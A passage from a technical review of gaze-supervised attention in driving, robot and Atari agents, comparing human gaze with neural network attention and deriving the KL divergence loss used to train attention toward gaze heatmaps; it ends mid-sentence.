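The eyes' usual lead over the hands might not help when a person is interrupted, because it seems to depend on the person choosing when to act. One of the tea-makers was putting the lid on a full kettle when someone pointed out that he was making tea for only one person. His body, eyes and hands all changed course within a tenth of a second of one another. This is a single observation, but a driver making an emergency stop is also responding to an interruption, so the driver's eyes may not lead either.

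An eye tracker does not detect covert attention, so nobody can tell from Zhuang and colleagues' recordings how often their drivers braked for something they had not looked at. This is an old problem in the field. *Computational models* (2015), a review of attention models, points out that researchers test these models against eye movements but seldom explicitly address the difference between overt and covert attention.

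### Recovering covert attention from play

Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to infer covert attention from people's actions. They trained two networks together, using eye-tracked recordings of four people playing six Atari games. One network takes the game screen and produces a mask over a 21 × 21 grid. The other predicts the player's action from the parts of the screen that the mask lets through. A penalty limits how much the mask can keep, so it should keep the parts that best predict the action, regardless of where the player was looking.

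Krauss and Yairi compared these masks with maps from a network trained on the players' gaze. When each kept 16% of the screen, the masks gave more accurate predictions of players' actions (*p* = 0.0093 across the six games). In Enduro, a racing game, the gaze maps kept the distant road and sometimes oncoming cars. The masks also kept the player's own car, which players could track with peripheral vision or from memory.

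We would expect this if gaze leaves out part of what people use. But Krauss and Yairi had trained the masks to predict actions and the gaze maps to predict gaze, which they acknowledge gave the masks an advantage. Something on the screen can also predict a player's action without the player attending to it, so the tool for measuring attention can also suffer from causal confusion. In Riverraid, the masks covered some scenery that has no effect on the game.

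Krauss and Yairi checked the masks against gaze because there is no record of covert attention. On their score, where random attention gets 1, masks from human play averaged 3.26 and masks from the play of trained agents averaged 2.49, so the human masks resemble human gaze more closely. But overlap with gaze can't confirm the parts of a mask that lie outside it, which are the parts that might be covert attention.

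The games also ran almost frame by frame, at no more than 20 frames a second, so players had more time to look directly at things than a driver has in an emergency. The gap between where people look and the information they use could well be larger in driving.

### Looking at things the task does not need

People also look at plenty of things the task doesn't need. One of Land's tea-makers looked out of the window twice while waiting for the tap water to warm up. During searches, people looked at many objects they never used.

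People can also look at an item and then reject it. In *Gazing at Rewards*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 15 people collect valuable items from crowded displays by clicking on them. They recorded 50,514 fixations and 12,851 clicks, or about four fixations per click. People may have needed some of those looks to rule items out, but a heatmap records looks at rejected and chosen items in the same way.

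The mechanics of eye movement also affect where people look. According to Tatler and colleagues, people prefer short movements to long ones and, in pictures, horizontal movements to others. These habits alone predicted where people looked more accurately than a salience model did. Thinking about something unrelated to the task can also affect gaze. In *Cognitive load affects gaze dynamics during real-world tasks*, Martinez-Cedillo, Gavrila and colleagues (2025) had people make tea and sandwiches while counting backwards. The counting affected both their gaze and their speed, although the kitchen task was the same.

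Researchers disagree about how much salience influences where people look. *Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making*, a review, puts the effect of visual features on attention at about the same size as the effect of task instructions. Tatler and colleagues think that salience explains little once people are moving and acting. They also doubt that "free viewing" of pictures shows how people look without a task, since viewers given no instructions probably choose their own purpose. Their argument supports recording gaze from people doing the task the agent has to learn.

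Many driving datasets do not meet that standard. In seven of the 11 earlier datasets that Zhuang and colleagues list, the people whose gaze was measured did not control the car. Some watched recordings and imagined they were driving. Zhuang and colleagues warn that this changes where people look. Their own 20 participants drove in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset, a steering wheel and pedals.

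Imagining a task preserves some of its influence on gaze. Walter, Freeman and Bex (2024), in *Quantifying task-related gaze*, showed 40 people photographs and asked them to look as if they were doing one of two jobs, such as making tea or unloading the dishwasher. A language model scored how closely each object's name was related to each job. People looked more at objects related to their own job than at those related to the other one. But they had nothing to pick up or steer, so their eyes could not lead an action and the just-in-time pattern could not appear.

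### From gaze points to a heatmap

An eye tracker produces a list of points. To turn them into a heatmap, researchers usually place a Gaussian, a smooth bell-shaped bump, on each point and add the bumps up:

H(x) = (1/Z) Σᵢ exp(−‖x − gᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Here *x* is a position in the image, *gᵢ* is the *i*-th gaze point, σ sets the width of the bump, and *Z* normalizes the map to sum to one.

Zhuang and colleagues set σ to one visual degree, which they give as the size of the foveola. Their headset's error was between 0.5 and 1.1 degrees, so the bump also roughly covers the uncertainty in gaze direction. Walter and colleagues based the smoothing width for their own maps only on that uncertainty, using their tracker's error of 0.375 degrees.

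With σ at one degree, a place one degree from a gaze point gets 61% of the peak value, a place two degrees away gets 14%, and a place three degrees away gets about 1%. The pedestrian 10 degrees away gets about 2 × 10⁻²² of the peak. Smoothing therefore doesn't restore peripheral vision to the record. Widening the bump enough to reach the pedestrian would also mark everything else within 10 degrees of the gaze point.

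Researchers also have to decide how much past gaze to include. Zhuang and colleagues combine the gaze points from the previous ten frames. Their dataset has 1.2 million frames from 600 minutes of driving, or about 33 a second, so ten frames would last about a third of a second, roughly one fixation. Krauss and Yairi include about three seconds of gaze, because people can combine what they see over about that long. They reduce the weight from 1 for the newest point to 0.1 for the oldest.

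The length of the gaze window matters when a driver checks a side road, looks ahead for a second and then pulls out. A window covering only the last third of a second before the car moves excludes the glance at the side road. A three-second window includes it, along with any idle glances from the same period.

### Predicting gaze instead of recording it

Zhuang and colleagues first used these recorded heatmaps to train a separate network that predicts where people would look, instead of training the driving agent on them directly. The network is a small U-Net, a convolutional network that takes an image and produces a map of the same scene. Its input is a segmentation image, in which each pixel has a label such as "road" or "car".

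An agent that learns by trial and error keeps getting into situations that no human driver was in, so no recorded gaze exists for those frames and it has to be predicted. The network can predict a gaze map for each frame in 0.005 seconds.

A predicted map may also be more reliable than one person's recording. Zhao, Lin and Zhu (2026), in *GAZEFLOW*, point out that a person who views the same scene twice won't repeat exactly the same gaze path, so a recording is only one sample of what the person might have looked at. Their network generates 50 possible paths for a video clip and builds each heatmap from all of them.

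Gaze also varies from person to person. In similar scenes, one of Zhuang's drivers, S07, looked mainly at the road fence, while another, S09, looked more at the car in front. Zhuang and colleagues treat such differences as possible distraction, which a network trained on data from all the drivers should smooth out.

S07 may not have been distracted, though. Land and colleagues mention that drivers on winding roads look near the inside of the bend because they steer by it. The participants had a steering wheel, but the agent only brakes and accelerates. If S07 was looking at the edge of the road to steer, the gaze marked what S07's task needed, and the agent's task is different.

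If most drivers look at pedestrians most of the time, pooling gaze from many drivers could help the network mark a pedestrian that a particular driver did not look at. But pooling also discards useful glances that few drivers make, such as when only one driver checks a gap between parked cars. The network also works from a single image, which doesn't show how fast another car is approaching or where the driver intends to go.

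### The test against a centred blob

Gaze predictors are easy to overrate because people often look near the middle of the view. *EVA* (Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) corrects for this by subtracting the score of a baseline that always looks at the centre. One image classifier tested in the paper, which views a picture in a series of glimpses, scored 0.654 on a common measure of similarity to human gaze, where 0.5 is chance. It scored −0.041 on the corrected measure, which also accounts for how the glimpses move.

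Zhuang and colleagues ran their own check, comparing their network with a Gaussian blob fixed at the centre of the image.

| Measure | Network | Centred blob | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.46 | 0.16 | higher |
| Similarity | 0.37 | 0.13 | higher |
| Normalised scanpath similarity | 0.54 | 0.52 | higher |
| KL divergence | 2.11 | 6.27 | lower |
| Information gain over the blob | 4.95 | 0 | higher |

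Correlation compares the predicted map with the gaze heatmap place by place, and similarity measures how much the two distributions overlap. On both, the network scores clearly higher than a blob that does not depend on the scene. It scores barely higher than the blob on normalised scanpath similarity, which rescales the predicted map to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages the map's values only at the places where people's gaze landed.

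Both scores are also low. A fixed, flat blob covering 4% of the image would match the network's score of 0.52 if only 14% of gaze points landed inside it. Each point inside the blob would add a large positive value to the score, while each point outside would add a small negative one.

The network beats the baseline by the widest margins on KL divergence and information gain, partly because of the choice of baseline. Both measures heavily penalise a map that gives almost no weight to a place where someone looked. The baseline is a compact blob, so it incurs this penalty whenever a driver looks to the side.

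Zhuang and colleagues take the high information gain as a sign that the network can predict how gaze changes with the task. The average of all the drivers' heatmaps would have been a better baseline than a centred blob. Drivers tend to look down the road, which may not be the exact middle of the image, so a network could beat the blob just by learning where drivers usually look.

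## How self-attention differs from human attention

Training can make an attention map more like a gaze heatmap regardless of what the two represent. So the third premise, that self-attention can learn to mark the places where people look, could be true even if self-attention has little in common with human attention. But the less they have in common, the less we can infer from a match between the maps about what the network is doing.

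### One fovea and many patches

People look at one place at a time, and what they see there helps them choose where to look next. A vision transformer, the standard kind of network that applies self-attention to image patches, receives all the patches at once and at the same resolution. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) describes this as uniform processing without the priority that human vision gives to the fovea. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, reports that some parts of the lowest layers already draw on most of the image, while others draw mostly on nearby patches.

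A driver who can't tell whether a dark shape is a pedestrian can get new information by looking straight at it, whereas self-attention can only reweight the information already in the patches' vectors.

Human attention is also scarce in a way that self-attention isn't. A driver who never looks at a sign probably can't read it. In self-attention, each row of weights sums to one, but a low weight doesn't remove anything from the network. Although the sky patch got 3% of the road patch's weight in the earlier example, it keeps its own vector and could get a large weight in another patch's row. Transformers also add the output of self-attention to each patch's existing vector instead of replacing it.

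The eyes point at one place at a time, but each layer of a transformer usually runs several self-attention operations in parallel, called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. A network with 12 layers and six heads per layer produces 72 sets of attention weights for a single image. Researchers who want one attention map have to average these or choose among them, and choosing the head that best matches gaze makes the network look more human than it is overall.

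In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) measured how tightly people and networks focus. They recorded the gaze of 49 people looking at 200 photographs. Some described the scene, while the others said what a person in it was paying attention to. They also trained four networks to write captions for the same two tasks. Each network's decoder, the component that produces the words, weighted 196 patches of the photograph as it wrote.

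People concentrated their gaze on the equivalent of 18 patches in one task and 26 in the other. The two networks with transformer decoders spread their attention weight over the equivalent of 91 to 148 patches. The other two networks, which used an older kind of decoder called an LSTM, spread theirs almost evenly over about 195.

Surprisingly, the LSTM decoders matched where people looked better than the transformers did. Their agreement with people was 81% to 89% as high as the agreement between people, compared with 47% to 74% for the transformers. An almost flat map can score well because Christian and colleagues used a rank correlation, which compares only the order of places from most to least attended. They also suggest that a diffuse map may get credit for covering places people looked at while exploring. Agreement between people was low, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.25, so even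 89% of it is not a close match.

### Four measures of similarity

Whether a network's attention looks human therefore depends partly on the measure. The table defines four common measures, all of which Zhuang and colleagues used to check their gaze predictor. *P* is the network's map and *Q* is the gaze heatmap, each summing to one, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of *P* or *Q*.

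| Measure | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | cov(P, Q) / (σ_P σ_Q) | 1 if the maps rise and fall together, 0 if they have no linear relation, −1 if they are exact opposites |
| KL divergence | Σ Q ln(Q / P) | 0 if the maps are identical, and higher the less weight the network gives to places people looked at |
| Normalised scanpath similarity | average of (P − μ_P) / σ_P over all fixations | how many standard deviations the fixated places lie above the map's average |
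| Histogram similarity | Σ min(P, Q) | the share of the two distributions that overlaps, from 0 to 1 |

Suppose a driver makes ten fixations in the four-patch example: seven on the oncoming car, one on the sidewalk, two on the road and none on the sky. The first column of results below uses the attention weights calculated earlier (0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03). The second swaps the weights of the car and the sidewalk.

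| Measure | Most weight on the car | Most weight on the sidewalk |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| KL divergence | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Normalised scanpath similarity | 1.01 | 0.00 |
| Histogram similarity | 0.83 | 0.43 |

The first map scores better on all four measures, but flattening a map affects them differently. If every weight moved 99% of the way to the average of 0.25, the network would treat the patches almost equally. The correlation would still be 0.94, but KL divergence would rise from 0.13 to about 0.57.

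The measures also differ in how they treat covert attention, which is attention to something without looking at it. Correlation penalises an agent for attending to things that people attend to only covertly, whereas KL divergence mainly penalises it for missing what people did look at. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used KL divergence alongside correlation for this reason. KL divergence only partly avoids the problem, because any weight an agent gives to one place reduces the weight available for others.

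### Grouping similar patches

Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023) think self-attention is misnamed, as they explain in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*. The weights come from a dot product, which they interpret as a measure of similarity. Each patch takes in the most information from the patches it resembles, and so comes to resemble them more. Over many layers, this sorts the image into groups of similar patches. Gestalt psychologists described grouping by similarity in human vision, and thought it happened before attention.

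Mehrani and Tsotsos add that information in a vision transformer flows only from the image to the output, so goals can't influence the processing. They argue that such a network could at best have the part of attention that depends on salience.

They tested five families of vision transformer. First, they used 1,800 images containing rows of two kinds of shape, which differed in one feature, such as colour or size. They compared the average output of self-attention for the two kinds, *A₁* and *A₂*, using the index |*A₁* − *A₂*| / (*A₁* + *A₂*), which is 0 when the network doesn't separate them. In a standard vision transformer, the index was above 0.2 in every layer.

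Mehrani and Tsotsos then tested whether the networks would pick out an odd item, as people do almost immediately. Each of 2,514 images had a grid of 49 shapes, one of which differed from the rest. They went through the peaks of each map from highest to lowest, treating each peak as a fixation. In most layers of the standard transformer, this procedure found the odd shape less often than chance. In 2,001 photographs of similar objects with one that differed, almost every network gave the odd object less weight than the other objects.

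The networks' failure to find odd items is only weak evidence about gaze supervision. Mehrani and Tsotsos examined the output of self-attention, after the attention weights had mixed the values, whereas gaze supervision acts on the weights. Their networks had also learned from ordinary photographs, and that training did not reward picking out the odd item.

The similarity argument is also incomplete. Queries and keys come from different learned transformations, so a patch's query can match the key of a patch that looks nothing like it, as the road's query matched the car's key in the earlier example. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, examined the attention weights of 16 networks on the same photographs of odd objects. In most networks, patches in early layers put most of their weight on objects of their own kind. In deeper layers,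 the weight shifted towards other objects and the background. The pattern depended on training, and one network trained to fill in hidden parts of images put more weight on similar objects in its later layers. So grouping describes the early layers of most of these networks fairly well but misses much of what happens in the later layers.

Some transformers group patches much as people do. Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, asked 72 students whether two dots on a photograph lay on the same object, and the students were right 90% of the time. A small classifier was right 91.9% of the time using only the vectors for the two dots' patches from DINOv3, a transformer trained without labels. With vectors from transformers trained on labelled photographs, it was right about 71% of the time. Grouping patches this way helps a network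 separate a pedestrian from the wall behind, but it doesn't show which of them matters to a driver.

The claim that goals have no influence on self-attention applies only to networks that receive just an image and whose sole task is to recognise it. Reinforcement learning trains an agent's parameters for a particular task, and in the robot policy of Pani and colleagues, a new instruction can change the attention weights on the same image.

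Gaze supervision could still do harm by disrupting grouping. If road patches use their weights to pool information about the road, a penalty that shifts weight to the oncoming car leaves less for pooling.

### Agents that play Atari games

Guo and colleagues tested whether an agent's attention becomes more human as it learns a task. They trained agents by reinforcement learning on six Atari games, without any gaze data. These agents had no self-attention to read, so the researchers blurred one small area of the screen at a time and measured how much the agent's internal response changed:

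S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I with the area around (i, j) blurred)‖²

Here *I* is the screen and π(*I*) is the set of numbers from which the agent's network computes its action probabilities. A large *S* means the agent is sensitive to that area. *S* comes closer than attention weights to measuring what the agent relies on, although Guo and colleagues caution that such maps are better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

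Like the driving agent, these agents got into many situations for which there was no recorded gaze, so Guo and colleagues used a network trained on experts' gaze to predict where an expert would have looked. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with real gaze on new frames.

Before training, the agents' maps had a correlation of 0.170 with the human maps, apparently because even an untrained network responds to salient features. The correlation rose to 0.320 after training. The maps of five agents trained in the same way had an average correlation of 0.924 with one another, so the agents had learned to attend to the game in similar ways that only partly matched human attention.

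The agents' attention became more similar to human attention as their game scores rose during training, with an average correlation of 0.813. Two things that both improve with practice will correlate even if neither affects the other, so a comparison of different learning algorithms is more informative. That comparison gave a correlation of 0.631 across five games. Agents that play well tend to attend more like people, but this could be because learning to play well makes their attention more human, so it doesn't show that making their attention more human would make them play better.

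Some of the differences came from how far ahead the agents planned. An agent's discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much it values later rewards compared with immediate ones. The agents' attention was most similar to human attention at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.9999, agents playing Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to break bricks, attended mainly to the display of remaining lives. People rarely look at it, probably because they can remember the number between occasional checks.

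Guo and colleagues also examined the frames just before agents lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents' attention was less humanlike than usual in these frames, and in one example the agent did not attend to an enemy that a person would have watched. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the agents' attention was more humanlike than usual. One Ms. Pac-Man agent attended to the ghost, much as a person would, and ran into it anyway. This casts doubt on the fourth premise, because an agent can attend to the right thing without having learned how to respond to it.

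### Heads that follow faces

Human-like attention can also appear without a reward or a task. *Emergence of Human-Like Attention in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa, 2024) compared 36 vision transformers with 104 people who had watched a 77-second video. Half of the networks had learned from labelled images, and the other half from unlabelled images by a method called DINO. The researchers treated the peak of each head's attention map in each frame as its gaze position, and measured how far the head's path through the video was from typical human gaze.

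The 12-layer DINO networks were about as close to typical human gaze as ordinary adults were, with no significant difference (*p* = 0.10). Networks of the same design trained with labels were much further away. Yamamoto and colleagues used the best five heads from each network, which makes the match look closer, but they did this for both kinds of network, so the choice of heads can't explain why DINO did better.

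The heads in the best layers fell into three clusters. Of 144 heads, 24 favoured faces, 92 covered whole bodies and 28 covered the background. The heads that favoured faces matched human gaze most closely, so averaging over all the heads would have hidden most of the resemblance.

Even these heads differed from human viewers in some respects. They spent 92% of the time on faces, compared with 65% for adults. In a clip of two boys talking, people switched between the boys four times in six seconds, while the heads stayed on the boy whose face was larger. In a second set of videos, the match with human gaze held for drama but was weaker for cartoons and weakest for nature films. The study shows that a network can learn a human-like bias toward faces, but it provides little evidence about top-down control because the people were watching videos instead of carrying out a task.

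### Two models that had never trained on gaze

Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested top-down control directly in two vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text. The models, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, have public weights, and neither was trained specifically on gaze.

The test used 4,887 photographs from COCO-Search18, the collection of search fixations. Ten other people had viewed the same photographs freely to prepare for a memory test. Zhang gave the models similar instructions. For a search, the model had to point to the target if it was clearly visible, and otherwise to the places it would check. For free viewing, it had to point to the places it would look at to remember the scene. Zhang collected 20 answers per photograph, kept up to five points from each, and smoothed them into a map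 as with the human fixations.

Zhang also made maps from the models' internal attention weights. For searches, Zhang took the weights from the word naming the target to the parts of the image and subtracted the weights from the rest of the instruction. For free viewing, Zhang used the word "remember" in place of the target word.

The table gives the average Pearson correlations. In the column headings, the model's instruction comes first and the people's task second.

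| Map | Target | Search, search | Search, free | Free, free | Free, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's answers | Present | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Qwen's answers | Absent | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Gemma's answers | Present | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Gemma's answers | Absent | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Qwen's weights | Present | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Qwen's weights | Absent | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
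| Gemma's weights | Present | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Gemma's weights | Absent | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

In every row, the model's map matched people's gaze more closely when they had the same goal as the model. This is less impressive for photographs containing the target, because the model only had to find the object, and people searching for it looked there too. When the target was absent, the model had to predict where it might be. COCO-Search18 includes only plausible target-absent searches, such as looking for a sink in a kitchen that doesn't show one, so people couldn't rule out the target from the type of room.

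Zhang also subtracted each free-viewing map from the search map for the same photograph, to see whether changing the goal moved the models' points in the same direction as people's eyes. When the target was absent, the directions matched at least roughly in 92% of photographs for Qwen and 87% for Gemma.

The models did not reproduce the order in which people looked during a search. Qwen's answers often began with the conclusion that the target was absent and then listed places where it might have been. A person has to look at those places before reaching that conclusion. Unlike human gaze, the models' search points also did not favour the centre of the photograph.

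Qwen writes out its reasoning before answering. Zhang found that this reasoning was closer in meaning to the target during searches, and closer to words such as "striking" and "noticeable" during free viewing. This is weaker evidence than the maps, partly because the free-viewing instruction was about which places were most likely to draw attention. Zhang also accepts that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

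For comparison, Zhang cites earlier results from a network trained on human fixations from the same collection. The network's correlations were 0.68 for searches with the target present, 0.54 for searches with the target absent, and 0.59 for free viewing. Qwen's answers had a higher correlation than the network when the target was present and lower correlations in the other two conditions.

These results weaken the case for recording gaze only to learn where someone with a given goal would look. On still photographs, a model with no gaze training can estimate this nearly as well as a network built for the purpose. Developers could use these estimates as training targets, or compare them with real gaze to see whether the recordings add anything. Zhang suggests using the models to predict where hazards might appear on the road, but notes that this would need testing on moving scenes.

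The case for training attention itself is less affected. The attention weights matched people less well than the answers did, even though Zhang had favoured the weights by choosing layers according to how well they matched human fixations on 54 pilot photographs. The comparison isn't quite even, because the weights came from one pass through the instruction, while the answers pooled 20 attempts and, in Qwen's case, followed a lot of reasoning. Still, a larger model alone doesn't seem to close the gap. Christian and colleagues' best network, with about 63 million parameters, matched gaze about as well as two general-purpose models with 7 and 9 billion.

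A robot policy built on a model like Qwen may therefore already have much of the knowledge that gaze would teach, even if its attention weights don't show it. Gaze supervision might help the policy use that knowledge, but Qwen gave good answers without human-like attention weights, so the policy might not need them either. The driving agent is different because it learns by trial and error with a small network and has no broad knowledge of scenes.

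### A model that steers its own attention

*GazeVLM* (Ebouky, Carrino et al., 2026) gives a vision-language model top-down control without using human gaze. While reasoning about a question, the model can produce a "look" action that names an object and gives the coordinates of a box around it. The model then writes down what is in the box and returns to the whole image.

During training, each look action changes the attention weights directly. Before the softmax, the method adds a penalty to the score of every image patch outside the box:

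penalty = −α D² / 2σ²

*D* is the patch's distance from the box, σ sets how quickly the penalty grows with distance, and α, set to 4, is the penalty's strength. A patch at distance σ gets a penalty of −2, which multiplies its weight relative to a patch inside the box by *e*⁻², or about 0.14. At distance 2σ, the factor is about 0.0003. Patches inside boxes the model has already looked at also stay unpenalised, so it can compare objects. The penalty ends when the look action ends.

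The model first learned from 11,080 worked examples produced by a much larger model. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct answers and valid boxes. After training, Ebouky and colleagues removed the penalty, so any remaining effect had to come from what the model had learned.

Much of the effect remained with the penalty switched off. The researchers measured the overlap between each box and the patches that received the most attention during the look action, on a scale from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.13 on the same text, while the trained model scored 0.36 without the penalty and only slightly more, 0.44, with it.

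Training also improved accuracy on two sets of questions about high-resolution images, from 79.5% to 83.4% on the first and from 73.6% to 78.0% on the second. Ebouky and colleagues also trained a version on the same examples and rewards but without the penalty. It still produced boxes but scored 79.0% and 74.4%, so nearly all of the gain depended on linking the boxes to attention during training. The gain appeared only after reinforcement learning. After training on the worked examples alone, the penalty had made almost no difference on the first set and had lowered the score on the second.

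This supports the third premise in a general form, because it shows that training can lastingly change where a network's attention goes, and that such a change can improve performance. But the model learned to attend to places that it had selected itself and that led to correct answers, and a person might not look at those places. The model also answered questions about still images and didn't have to act on what it saw.

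GazeVLM still lacks the fovea's ability to capture fine detail where the eye is pointed. When an object covers only a few pixels, its detail is lost as the network turns the image into tokens, and Ebouky and colleagues note that no change to the weights can recover it. They suggest letting the model process that part of the image again as a fallback, which would be closer to moving the eyes.

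## How gaze is turned into a training signal

Gaze supervision penalises a network during training when its attention map differs from a gaze heatmap, and the trained agent doesn't need gaze data. Several other methods also use gaze, but most of them still need it after training.

### Other ways to use gaze

The simplest alternative is to give the network gaze as an extra input. AGIL (attention guided imitation learning), a method for playing Atari games, has two parallel pathways, one for the game screen and one for the screen multiplied by a gaze mask, which darkens whatever people would not look at. The network averages the two results and then picks an action. A separate network predicts the gaze, so nobody has to wear an eye tracker while the agent plays, but the agent needs a prediction for every frame. *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (Saran, Zhang and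 colleagues, 2020) argues that much of AGIL's improvement comes from its extra parameters and from having gaze during play.

Some researchers change the image instead. They crop it around the gaze point or foveate it, which means keeping full detail near the gaze point and less elsewhere. The agent then needs recorded or predicted gaze when it is deployed. If the predicted gaze misses a pedestrian, the detail the agent needed is lost before the image reaches the network.

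Koorathota, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze-Informed Vision Transformers*, tried a harsher version on driving images. They enlarged the area the driver had fixated and set every pixel outside it to zero. For comparison, they also used randomly shifted and rotated masks. This method requires a gaze map for every image to be masked.

Gaze-modulated dropout is a related but milder method. Dropout randomly switches off units in a network, and in this version gaze determines the probability of that happening at each location in the image. Saran and colleagues point out that this method needs gaze during both training and use.

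A robot can also follow the live gaze of the person it is helping. *Gaze2Act* (2026) maps the user's gaze point into the robot's camera view and marks it with an outline of the object and a heatmap. It also feeds the gaze directly into the part of the network that generates movements. This requires an eye tracker while the robot is in use. Predicting where people usually look would be a poor substitute, because the method uses gaze to find out which object this particular user wants.

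*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods that, like gaze supervision, need gaze only for training. In one, the network predicts the person's gaze coordinates along with the action. It has to encode where the person would look, but it could choose actions without using that information. The other method blurs the unfixated parts in one copy of each image and the fixated parts in a second copy. It then trains the network to represent the original more like the first copy than the second.

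*ActGaze* (2026) takes its "gaze" targets from a trained policy rather than from people. It freezes the policy, alters the input images to find the regions that matter to the policy's actions, and uses those regions as the targets. This may be a good way to train a robot, but it can't support an argument based on how people look at things.

### The standard loss

The two robot studies, one by Pani and Yang and one by Pani and colleagues, use the same method. It changes the loss, the number that training minimizes.

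The first step is to pool the heatmap *H* into a distribution *G* over patches, by adding up the heat inside each patch and dividing by the total for the image:

Gⱼ = (sum of H over the pixels in patch j) / (sum of H over the whole image)

If the values in a heatmap add up to 200 and those inside the patch with the oncoming car add up to 140, that patch gets 0.7. With several cameras, each view has its own *G*.

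The second step is to read a distribution *S* from the network. *S* consists of the attention weights that a query made from the written instruction gives to the patches. Like *G*, it has one number per patch and sums to one.

The third step is to add the mismatch to the ordinary loss:

L = L_action + λ KL(G‖S), where KL(G‖S) = Σⱼ Gⱼ ln(Gⱼ / Sⱼ)

L_action measures how far the policy's movements are from the demonstrator's. The number λ sets how much the gaze term counts.

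Take the earlier four patches, showing an oncoming car, the sidewalk, the road and the sky, and suppose that *G* is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). A network that spreads its attention evenly has *S* = (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), so the divergence is

0.7 ln(0.7/0.25) + 3 × 0.1 ln(0.1/0.25) = 0.721 − 0.275 = 0.446

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If training moves *S* to (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15), it falls to

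0.7 ln(0.7/0.55) + 3 × 0.1 ln(0.1/0.15) = 0.169 − 0.122 = 0.047

Moving the car's weight two-thirds of the way from 0.25 to 0.7 cuts the penalty by almost 90%. Most of the penalty comes from large mismatches, so a network whose attention is roughly right would gain little more by copying gaze exactly.

### What the penalty does to attention

Training works by gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to some number in the network tells how fast the loss rises as that number rises, and training moves the number the other way. For attention, the numbers to look at are the logits, the scores *z* that go into the softmax. Since ln Sⱼ = zⱼ − ln Σ eᶻ, raising zₖ by a small amount changes ln Sⱼ by −Sₖ times that amount, plus the amount itself when *j* is *k*. *G* sums to one, so

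∂KL(G‖S) / ∂zₖ = −Σⱼ Gⱼ (1[j = k] − Sₖ) = Sₖ − Gₖ

where 1[j = k] is 1 when the two patches are the same and 0 otherwise.

So the gradient on each patch's logit is the patch's attention weight minus its share of the gaze. For the evenly spread network, the gradient is −0.45 for the car and 0.15 for each of the other patches. One gradient descent step of size 1 raises the car's weight from 0.25 to 0.38 and cuts the divergence from 0.446 to 0.213.

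The full loss also contains L_action, which has its own gradient on the same logits. Training settles where the two cancel:

Sₖ = Gₖ − (1/λ) ∂L_action/∂zₖ

This formula assumes that the logits for one image can change independently of those for other images. In a real network, all images share the same parameters, so the formula is only a rough guide to the effect of λ. Suppose the gradient of the action loss with respect to a patch's logit is 0.0001. If λ is 0.001, that gradient can hold the patch's weight 0.1 away from the gaze value. If λ is 10, the difference is only 0.00001, and the network has to copy the heatmap almost regardless of what the task requires.

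Even a small λ can have a large effect when the action loss is about the same wherever the agent attends. In the town where the driving agent trained, attending to the car may have earned it little more reward than attending to the sidewalk, so a small λ could be enough to shift its attention to the car. If gaze supervision prevents causal confusion, this seems the most likely mechanism.

### The opposite direction

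KL divergence is not symmetric. The standard direction weights the mismatch at each location by how much people looked there. Researchers could have used the reverse, KL(S‖G) = Σ S ln(S/G), which weights it by the network's attention instead.

Suppose a driver divides almost all their gaze between the oncoming car and a pedestrian, so that *G* is (0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01). One network attends almost entirely to the car, with weights (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), and another attends evenly to all four patches.

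| | KL(G‖S), the standard direction | KL(S‖G), the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|
| Attends only to the car | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| Attends evenly | 0.60 | 1.27 |

The network that covers everything the driver looked at scores better under the standard direction, even though half its attention is wasted. Under the opposite direction, the network that gives no attention to the pedestrian scores better, because the driver did look at the one place it attends to.

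The opposite direction would also penalize the network much more for matching the driver's covert attention. If the driver notices a pedestrian from the corner of the eye, the heatmap is almost zero at the pedestrian. If its value on that patch were 10⁻²² and the network gave the patch a quarter of its attention, the patch would add about 12 nats to the loss, compared with effectively zero in the standard direction.

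### The coverage-based gaze loss

Saran and colleagues chose the standard direction to allow for covert attention. They had also found that a strong Breakout agent attended to more places than people look at.

Before designing the loss, the researchers checked whether the measure reflected the task. They compared the attention of agents trained by reinforcement learning on six Atari games with predicted human gaze, using 100 images per game. The divergence between attention and gaze was 1.72 to 3.55 when both came from the same game, and 3.13 to 14.61 when they came from different games. For each game's gaze, the agent trained on that game was the closest match, though in Phoenix its divergence was only slightly lower than the next closest agent's (3.55 versus 3.59).

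Their agents are convolutional networks, which have no attention weights. As a stand-in, Saran and colleagues take the output of the last convolutional layer, combine its channels into a single map *f*, and put that through a softmax to get *f′*. The coverage-based gaze loss is

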